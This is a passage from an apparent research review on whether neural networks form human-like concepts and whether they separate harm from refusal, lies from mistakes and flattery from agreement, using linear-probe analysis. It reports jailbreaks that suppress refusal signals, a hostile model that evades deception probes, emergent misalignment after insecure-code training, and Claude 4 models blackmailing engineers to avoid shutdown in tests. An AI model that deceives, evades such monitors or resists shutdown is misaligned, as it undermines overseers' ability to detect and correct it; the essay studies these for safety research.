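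The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.92. The models mentioned emotions too rarely and relied too much on word associations. Larger models did not do reliably better. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, so on this task they converged without matching human concepts.

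However, the models did much better when the researchers directly asked them to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated maximum of 0.87, and larger models generally did better. The gap remained on the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, where models reached 78% of the human maximum when rating but only 32% when listing properties. The models must therefore have much of the information about what abstract concepts involve, but use it differently when they answer freely.

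Part of this difference may come from training models to be helpful assistants. Models without that training were moderately closer to people but showed the same general pattern. The task also does not test which cases a concept covers. A person might think of a courtroom on hearing *justice* while a model lists "fairness" and "law", and the two could still agree on which decisions are just.

The ratings for sensory qualities, such as taste and touch, remained far below the human maximum. A different Xu and colleagues reported a similar weakness in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to Chlapanis and colleagues' summary of that study, language models' ratings matched people's well on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, but less well on sensory and motor ones. This is evidence against the idea that text alone can teach every part of a human concept. It is weaker evidence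 against natural abstractions, because people learn what a rose smells like by smelling one, and a language model never does.

### How much people agree with each other

A network cannot match human concepts perfectly if people's own concepts differ. Lewis and colleagues measured these differences in 35 languages from 11 families. They trained separate word vectors on the Wikipedia articles in each language, then compared how far apart the same pairs of words were in different languages.

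Relations between words were much more similar across languages within a domain, such as food or parts of the body, than between domains. In most languages *earth* is close to *sun*, for example, but languages differ in how close words about astronomy are to words about religion. Concrete words also had more similar relations across languages than abstract words did. An earlier study by Thompson and colleagues found no such effect, but it compared each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours. Meanings were more similar between languages whose speakers live closer together or have more similar cultures. Jackson and colleagues found much the same influence of geography on words for emotions.

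Wikipedia covers different topics in different languages, which could have caused some of these differences. So Lewis and colleagues repeated the analysis with essays that 38,500 people with 35 native languages had written in English for a language test. The essays answered the same set of questions and used the same vocabulary, but the pattern remained. The differences between groups were smaller, though still present, in essays with high marks. Learning English therefore seems to change some, but not all, of the associations that people bring from their first language.

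This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that models agree on the broad picture and differ on details, because the two results are about different scales. A cluster of food words contains many items, so languages can agree that bread and soup belong together and still differ on which foods are most alike. In both cases, the best-supported agreement is about which things belong in the same general group.

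Some colexifications are therefore more informative than others. Languages often agree on relations within a domain, such as the one between finger and toe. Lewis and colleagues found the most variation in relations between domains, such as the one between bark and skin, which connects plants with bodies. When many unrelated languages use one word for the same two concepts from different domains, that is stronger evidence that people keep noticing the same similarity.

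The results count against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which everyone has the same concepts with the same relations between them. People have nearly identical brains, yet their concepts vary with culture and environment. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. Compact summaries can be useful even if there are several good ways to summarise something. The evidence from languages fits the "useful" version better, especially for abstract concepts.

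### Networks that learned from people

Nearly all of these networks learned from things that people wrote, photographed or labelled. They may have learned human concepts because those concepts were in the data, which could happen even if the concepts are not natural. As with related languages, the number of examples can mislead, because 21 language models trained on many of the same web pages do not provide 21 independent pieces of evidence.

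The models that each learned one language only partly avoid this problem. Their similarity can't come from a shared text or vocabulary, but English and German writers have the same kind of brain, live similar lives, and have been translating each other for centuries. If all people arranged their concepts in a way that suited only human needs, models trained separately on English and German would still resemble each other.

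The agreement between text models and image models is a better reply. Some vision models, including the DINOv2 models that Koepke and colleagues used, learned without captions or category names, so their broad categories are unlikely to come from language. But people chose what to photograph and how to frame it, and cameras record roughly what human eyes can see. The agreement therefore supports a narrower claim than convergence among all learners, namely that learners converge when they are trained on the world as people see and photograph it.

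Models that learn by predicting what will happen in an environment could offer a more independent test, if people had not selected or described the data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some evidence that such models converge when they learn the same environment, but also that their architecture limits how far. Even if they converged fully, researchers would still have to check whether the models' summaries correspond to things that people have words for.

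For AI safety, it might be enough for a system to copy human concepts. A system that learned the concept of a tree from human writing would have a human-like concept, even if other learners would have grouped plants differently. But researchers can rely less on a copied concept when the system meets something its training data did not cover, because the system may have no way to work out what people would call it. If the concept also follows a real division in the world, that division gives the system a basis for keeping the same boundary in new cases.

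This is a greater concern for some concepts than for others. As another commenter on Wentworth's post observed, a concept is more likely to be natural if it depends mainly on the thing it describes than if it depends on the history of the people who use it. Trees would be much the same without us, but the human idea of justice probably depends heavily on our social instincts.

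## Are harm, deceit and other safety-relevant concepts kept as distinct as people expect?

A deception detector that reacted to honest mistakes would raise so many false alarms that people might start ignoring it. Similarly, if a model represents flattery and agreement in the same way, training it to flatter less could also make it disagree with users who are right.

Many of these detectors are linear probes. A linear probe is a direction, w, and its score for a vector h is

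score = w · h

A probe for lies flags an input when its score passes a threshold. Suppose a toy network represents a lie as (1, 0) and a mistake as (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8 between them. A probe that points along the lie's vector scores the lie at 1 and the mistake at 0.8. If a mild lie scores 0.7, any threshold low enough to catch it will also flag the mistake.

A probe along (0.6, −0.8) would score the lie at 0.6 and the mistake at 0. A probe would learn a direction like this if its training examples included mistakes labelled as innocent. A detector can therefore separate two concepts that are close together, as long as the people who train it think of the neighbouring concept. Much of the research below is about neighbouring concepts that people didn't think of.

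### Moral words in CLICS

German *böse* covers both angry and evil, but few other languages do the same. CLICS's *Concept BE ANGRY* lists only one case in CLICS⁴ of a single word for being angry and evil. Other moral concepts share words more often:

| Pair | Recorded cases | Language families | Edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake, fault | 71 | not listed | CLICS³ |
| Bad, evil | 52 | 11 | CLICS³ |
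| Lie, deceit | 43 | 14 | CLICS³ |
| Mistake, wrong | 37 | not listed | CLICS³ |
| Bad, wrong | 27 | 16 | CLICS³ |
| Fault, sin | 7 | not listed | CLICS³ |
| Deceit, wrong | 5 | not listed | CLICS³ |
| Anger, bad | 4 | 4 | CLICS³ |
| Lie, wrong | 2 | 2 | CLICS⁴ |
| Lie, mistake | none listed | none listed | CLICS³ |

More languages use one word for bad and evil than for bad and wrong, but they come from fewer families, because 22 of the 52 languages are Sino-Tibetan. The link between bad and wrong may therefore have arisen independently more often.

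The count for bad and evil rises to 749 in CLICS⁴, according to CLICS's *Concept BAD*. Most of the increase comes from CLICS⁴ splitting broad entries. Linguists had recorded 672 words under the single label "bad or evil", according to the appendix by Tjuka and colleagues. Without these words, only about 77 cases would remain.

Very small counts in CLICS⁴ mean little, because it also has two cases in which "bad" shares a word with "cat" and two in which it shares one with "deer". The two cases for "lie" and "wrong" are a little more convincing, because both languages, Erzya Mordvin and Rotuman, also use the same word for "deceit".

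The count for mistake and fault looks the most relevant to AI safety, because a deception detector has to tell deliberate acts from innocent mistakes. CLICS's *Concept FAULT* defines a fault as responsibility for something a person deliberately did or failed to do, and 71 word lists give one word for both fault and mistake. But English *fault* can also mean a defect, so some linguists may have written down the local word for that instead. If they didn't, many languages use the same word for a deliberate fault and an innocent mistake.

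English labels cause other problems. CLICS³ records three cases in which one word means both "tell a lie" and "sleep", perhaps because somebody took *lie* to mean "recline". Lie and deceit often share a word in CLICS³, but for CLICS⁴, CLICS's *Concept DECEIVE* lists only one case in which the verbs "lie" and "deceive" share a word, compared with 43 for "deceive" and "swindle".

CLICS appears to have no entries for flattery or sycophancy, or for harm in the general sense that AI companies use. The nearest entries are "praise", which shares a word with "worship" in five languages, and "damage or injure". The database also can't show how people feel about an act. For example, Bislama's closest word to the verb *lie* is *giaman*, which refers to something fairly common and sometimes necessary, according to NSM Approach, a website on comparing meanings across languages.

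### Harmfulness and refusal

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal often occur together in the training data. A network could easily learn one feature for both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

Zhao and colleagues compared a model's vectors at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after a few markers that end the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers were missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at the markers.

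Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of vectors, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. The informative cases were the model's errors:

| Place in the prompt | Harmful requests it accepted are closer to | Harmless requests it refused are closer to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the request | Other harmful requests | Other harmless requests |
| End of the prompt | Other accepted requests | Other refused requests |

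The model's vectors therefore reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt.

Subtracting the centre of one cluster from the centre of the other gives a direction for harmfulness or for refusal. In Meta's Llama 2, the cosine between these two directions was only about 0.1. This alone is fairly weak evidence that the model separates the two concepts, because the directions come from different positions in the prompt, and a network could represent the same concept differently at each position.

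Steering gives better evidence. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the vectors for a harmless request made the models refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues used a different question to distinguish the two. They asked the model whether a request, such as one for help making a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". If the directions had represented the same thing, they should have had the same effect.

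The meaning of the refusal direction is less clear. Adding this direction produced "No" for harmful requests, where the correct answer was "Certainly". A reader of the LessWrong summary objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by producing words typical of refusals. So the tested models seem to represent harmfulness separately, but may not have a general concept of declining to help.

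Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a detector that used only the refusal signal would miss them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in Alibaba's Qwen2. It was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model for screening prompts.

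A model can therefore also represent a request as harmful and still comply. *HARC* (2026) again found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and it describes a way to fine-tune models to couple them, because safety researchers want the two concepts to be less independent than they are by default.

Models may not represent harmfulness as a single concept. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can differ from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A harmfulness probe trained on requests about weapons might therefore work less well on requests about fraud, even though people would call both harmful.

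### Lies and mistakes

A lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Whether it actually is false is a separate matter:

| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker believes it | Honest and correct | Honest mistake |
| Speaker disbelieves it | Attempted lie that happens to be true | Lie |

If researchers use only simple facts that a model knows, such as the locations of cities, the data contain no honest mistakes or accidental truths. Every false statement is also one that the model represents as false. A probe trained on such data could have learned to detect falsehood, disbelief or an instruction to deceive, and its accuracy on similar data won't show which. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for the reverse problem of often counting a model's lack of knowledge as deception.

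Probes can also learn something about the wording. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes earlier work in which probes that did well on affirmative sentences often failed on negated ones. Here is a toy version, in which the first number records whether a sentence is true, and the second does the same for affirmative sentences but flips for negated ones:

| Sentence | Vector | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
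| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sky is blue | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| The sky is green | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| The sky is not green | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| The sky is not blue | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two sentences can separate them with either (1, 0) or (1, 1), and (1, 1) gives a wider margin. A probe that uses (1, 1) fails completely on the other two sentences. The remedy found in the earlier work is consistent with this explanation, since it uses one direction for truth and another for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

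A perfect probe for disbelief would still not be a deception detector, because a speaker can knowingly say something false without deceiving anyone, as an actor playing a flat-earther does. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and reports failures on this kind of role-play. It notes that the probes differ mainly in their training data, and that some so-called deception probes are effectively lie detectors. A speaker can also deceive by staying silent or by saying something true but misleading, so *AgentDecept* (2026) trains separate probes for falsifying, concealing and equivocating.

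People may also expect a deception probe to detect malice. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that its probe flagged 96% of responses from a hostile model that hid its aims, but only 21% from an equally hostile model that had learned to treat its hostility as justified.

These failures would matter less if models had one feature that activated whenever they deceived anyone, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls the easy case for a detector. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and found that accuracy depended on the model. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but were 70–80% accurate on those above 7 billion parameters and over 90% accurate on versions trained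 to reason step by step.

They then looked for further directions that encode deception. After finding a direction w of length 1, they removed it from every vector:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

The new vectors have no component along w, so a probe trained on them must use a different direction. Repeating this gives a series of directions, each at right angles to the others. Boxo and colleagues found 20 directions that encode deception in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in larger models.

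A hundred directions might mean that the model represents many kinds of deception. But a single concept could also produce many directions, and some of them might reflect differences in tone or vocabulary between deceptive and honest arguments. Running the same procedure on a simple contrast, such as fingers versus toes, would show whether 100 is unusual.

These accuracy figures don't directly measure whether networks confuse lies with mistakes. To find out, researchers could collect false answers that a model gives when it is trying to be accurate, and false answers that it gives when told to lie about things it knows. They could then use a probe trained on lies and true statements, but never on mistakes, to score both sets. If the probe scored the mistakes nearly as high as the lies, it would be detecting falsehood rather than lying.

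CLICS lists no language with one word for lying and making a mistake, although both have some connection to "wrong". Lying and deceit often share a word. Deception probes often turn out to be lie detectors, but this is weak evidence that networks confuse the two, because the researchers chose the training examples and may themselves have treated lying and deceit as the same thing.

### Flattery and agreement

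A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5 is either bad at arithmetic or being sycophantic. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent this kind of agreement differently from agreement with a correct answer, and whether either resembles praise such as "You are brilliant".

One study used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. To rule out ignorance as the reason for a wrong answer, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They then calculated separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's vectors for responses that showed it and subtracted the average for responses that didn't.

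In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, showed the same pattern.

A monitor that read only the early layers would therefore treat the model's agreement with a user the same way whether the user was right or wrong. Minegishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, which separated the different meanings of a word better in later layers.

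Vennemeyer and colleagues also added each direction to the models' vectors (or subtracted it, for genuine agreement) and measured how often each behaviour occurred. These are the average changes across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Behaviour they steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
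| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is strong evidence that developers can reduce one behaviour without much effect on the others, at least on simple questions. But it doesn't show that the models have a concept of sycophancy. The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so the direction for sycophantic agreement might combine "agreeing" with "saying something false". A comparison with false answers that contradict the user would help rule this out. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

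The separation was weaker on harder questions. On a set about common misconceptions, steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. In longer conversations, the sycophantic direction made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

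Praise was probably easy to separate because the researchers added it to answers as a compliment to the user. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, most of the sycophantic praise was for users' work. "This is a superb essay" is flattery, but it is also a judgement of the essay, which is dishonest if the essay is poor. Such flattery may share more features with agreement than "You are brilliant" does.

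Successful steering is poor evidence that a concept is unified. Earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole, which is possible even if it has separate parts. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from a mixture still overlaps with each component. For example, if agreement is (1, 0) and praise is (0, 1), their average points along (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with both. Steering along it changes both behaviours, even though their own directions are perpendicular.

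Sycophantic agreement may itself have several causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) observes that one model might agree to win approval and another to avoid conflict, and both could get the same sycophancy score. A remedy for one cause might not work for the other.

### From bad code to malice

Emergent misalignment is the best-known possible example of models lumping too much together. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. People usually regard writing insecure code and wishing others harm as quite different, but the models might have had a single concept for both.

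OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other domains, after reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. It traced the effect to features for misaligned personas. Strengthening the most influential one, a "toxic persona" feature, made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model better behaved. A little further training on harmless data, even data unrelated to ethics, could also reverse the misalignment.

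On this account, the models may be drawing an inference about what kind of character would write such code. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, so it has to work out who is likely to have written a passage. Bayes' rule describes how to do this:

P(character | text) ∝ P(character) × P(text | character)

Suppose a model starts by giving 90% probability to a competent and well-meaning programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. These programmers write insecure code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. After one insecure program, the probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%, so carelessness is the most likely explanation. But after ten insecure programs, the probability of malice is over 99.9%, because even a careless programmer would almost certainly have written some secure ones.

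The example shows that a learner could infer malice from bad code without confusing the two, although fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule. The learner could only make this inference if it had separate concepts of carelessness and malice.

A control experiment supports this view. Betley and colleagues changed the training data so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure, but the models mostly stayed well behaved. In this context the code isn't evidence of malice, because a helpful person would also write it if a teacher asked.

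Later tests have supported the persona explanation in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

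Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text related to these features. They kept finding stories about villains, domination and the use of power to do harm. This suggests that the features come from fiction and other human writing.

A feature that seems to explain a model's misalignment might be a result of the fine-tuning rather than the cause of the misalignment. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any harmful training and compares their effects with those of an equal number of random directions. This control matters because disturbing a network in almost any way can change its behaviour.

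There are several other explanations:

- **Persona collapse.** *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. This would be lumping in a more literal sense. As a test, it suggests harmful fine-tuning with an extra objective that preserves how the model plays each character. If the assistant still became malicious, collapse would not be necessary for the effect.
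- **An easy solution.** Being harmful in general may be simpler for a network to learn than being harmful only when writing code. This doesn't conflict with the persona account, since existing persona features could be what makes the general solution easy.
- **Superposition.** Features for insecure code and malice might overlap by accident. But such overlaps should differ between separately trained networks, so the similar results in four open models count against this as the main cause.
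- **Weaker refusals.** Zhao and colleagues suggest that training a model to accept harmful requests on one topic weakens a refusal signal that all topics share. This could explain why a model becomes more compliant in general, but not why one trained on code would volunteer malicious opinions.

### Whether "faulty" and "evil" share a feature

English speakers call both a broken brake and a murderer *bad*. In CLICS⁴, words for "bad" also cover "evil", "wrong" and "rotten" in dozens of languages, but they cover "broken" in only two. A model could have learned a general feature for badness from how these words are used, or from people's dislike of all these things. Training the model to write faulty code might strengthen that feature and so also make the model more evil.

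The evidence on emergent misalignment doesn't favour this explanation. The features that Vetter and colleagues found concern characters who manipulate and dominate others, not spoiled food or broken machines. The security-class experiment is also hard to reconcile with it, because the code was equally faulty. But neither study tested for a general feature for badness, which could still contribute to the effect.

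To test whether a network keeps "faulty" and "evil" distinct, researchers could compute a direction for each and measure the cosine similarity between them. The "faulty" direction would come from sentences about things that fail without anyone being to blame, such as a cracked pipe or a calculator with a flat battery. The "evil" direction would come from sentences about highly competent villains. Both kinds of sentence are unpleasant, which could be enough to make the similarity high. The researchers would therefore also need to compute a direction for unpleasantness without fault or malice, from sentences about grief or bad weather, and remove it from both directions before comparing them.

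If the directions still overlapped, steering could show whether the overlap affects the model's behaviour. Adding the "faulty" direction should make a model's work worse. If it also made the model express hostility towards people, and a random direction of the same length did not, that would be direct evidence of a shared feature. Researchers could then suppress the direction while fine-tuning a model on insecure code, to see whether this weakened emergent misalignment.

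Another test is to train models on different kinds of faulty code. Code with occasional, obvious and varied errors looks careless, whereas code that always contains a hidden security hole looks deliberate. If models confuse faulty with evil, training on either kind should cause broad misalignment. But if they infer what kind of person would write the code, the careless code should mostly make them careless.

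### When training changes too little

Emergent misalignment suggests that a little training in bad behaviour can have broad effects, but training in good behaviour often has narrower effects than its designers want. In tests with fictional ethical dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of them.

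Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in a dilemma very similar to those in the tests. The rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it down to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the model's results on separate, automated audits of its behaviour, so it had learned to behave well in only one kind of situation.

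Another set of examples looked much less like the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, but the AI itself was never in a position to do anything wrong. Training on these examples still did as well on the test as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it gave better results on the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial, as the rate of bad behaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

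One plausible reason is that an example of good behaviour without reasons fits many explanations. The AI might object to blackmail or to all wrongdoing, or it might just have recognised a test. Probes have the same problem, because a few examples can fit several directions and training may pick a narrow one. A stated reason why blackmail is wrong also applies to cases that look nothing like the example.

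What a model has already learned about its own character also seems to affect how it generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

Claude may have misbehaved in the tests for reasons other than a narrow concept of wrongdoing. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the tests as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction would. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name. Most of its safety training had also consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools it could use in the tests. Claude may have represented blackmail as wrong but failed to act on it, just as models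 can represent a jailbreak as harmful and still comply. Reading a harmfulness probe during the tests could help distinguish a narrow concept from one that the model doesn't apply.

### Would colexification have predicted any of this?

No study seems to have compared colexification with how well neural networks separate harm from refusal, lies from mistakes or flattery from agreement, or with emergent misalignment. Any link is therefore an inference, and CLICS provides little basis for it.

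CLICS's *Concept REFUSE* lists words for "refuse" that also mean "deny" in 128 cases, "push" in 30 and "forbid" in 12, but it lists no concept of harm. This is unsurprising, because harmful requests and refusals are related by occurring together, as coffee and cups are, and not by being similar. Someone relying on colexification might have guessed correctly that models would separate harm from refusal, but only because languages have separate words for almost any two concepts.

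The evidence for personas suggests that the link between "bad" and "evil" does not explain emergent misalignment. Someone might still have used that link to predict that models would lump faulty things with evil ones, and the prediction would have looked successful.

A perfect match between colexification frequency and closeness in a network would be weak evidence if it covered only a few pairs of concepts. If a researcher ranked four pairs by each measure, the two rankings would match exactly 1 time in 24 by chance. A larger test could use related concepts in CLICS, such as bad, evil, wrong, mistake, fault, blame, guilty, sin, crime, lie, deceit and betray. These 12 concepts make 66 pairs, although many have few or no recorded colexifications.

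Languages often use one word for "fault" and "mistake", but not for "lie" and "mistake". If neural networks confuse concepts that share a word, a probe trained to detect guilt or wrongdoing should flag honest mistakes more often than a probe trained to detect lies. Researchers could test this by training both probes on the same model, with no mistakes in the training examples, and counting how many mistakes each one flags.
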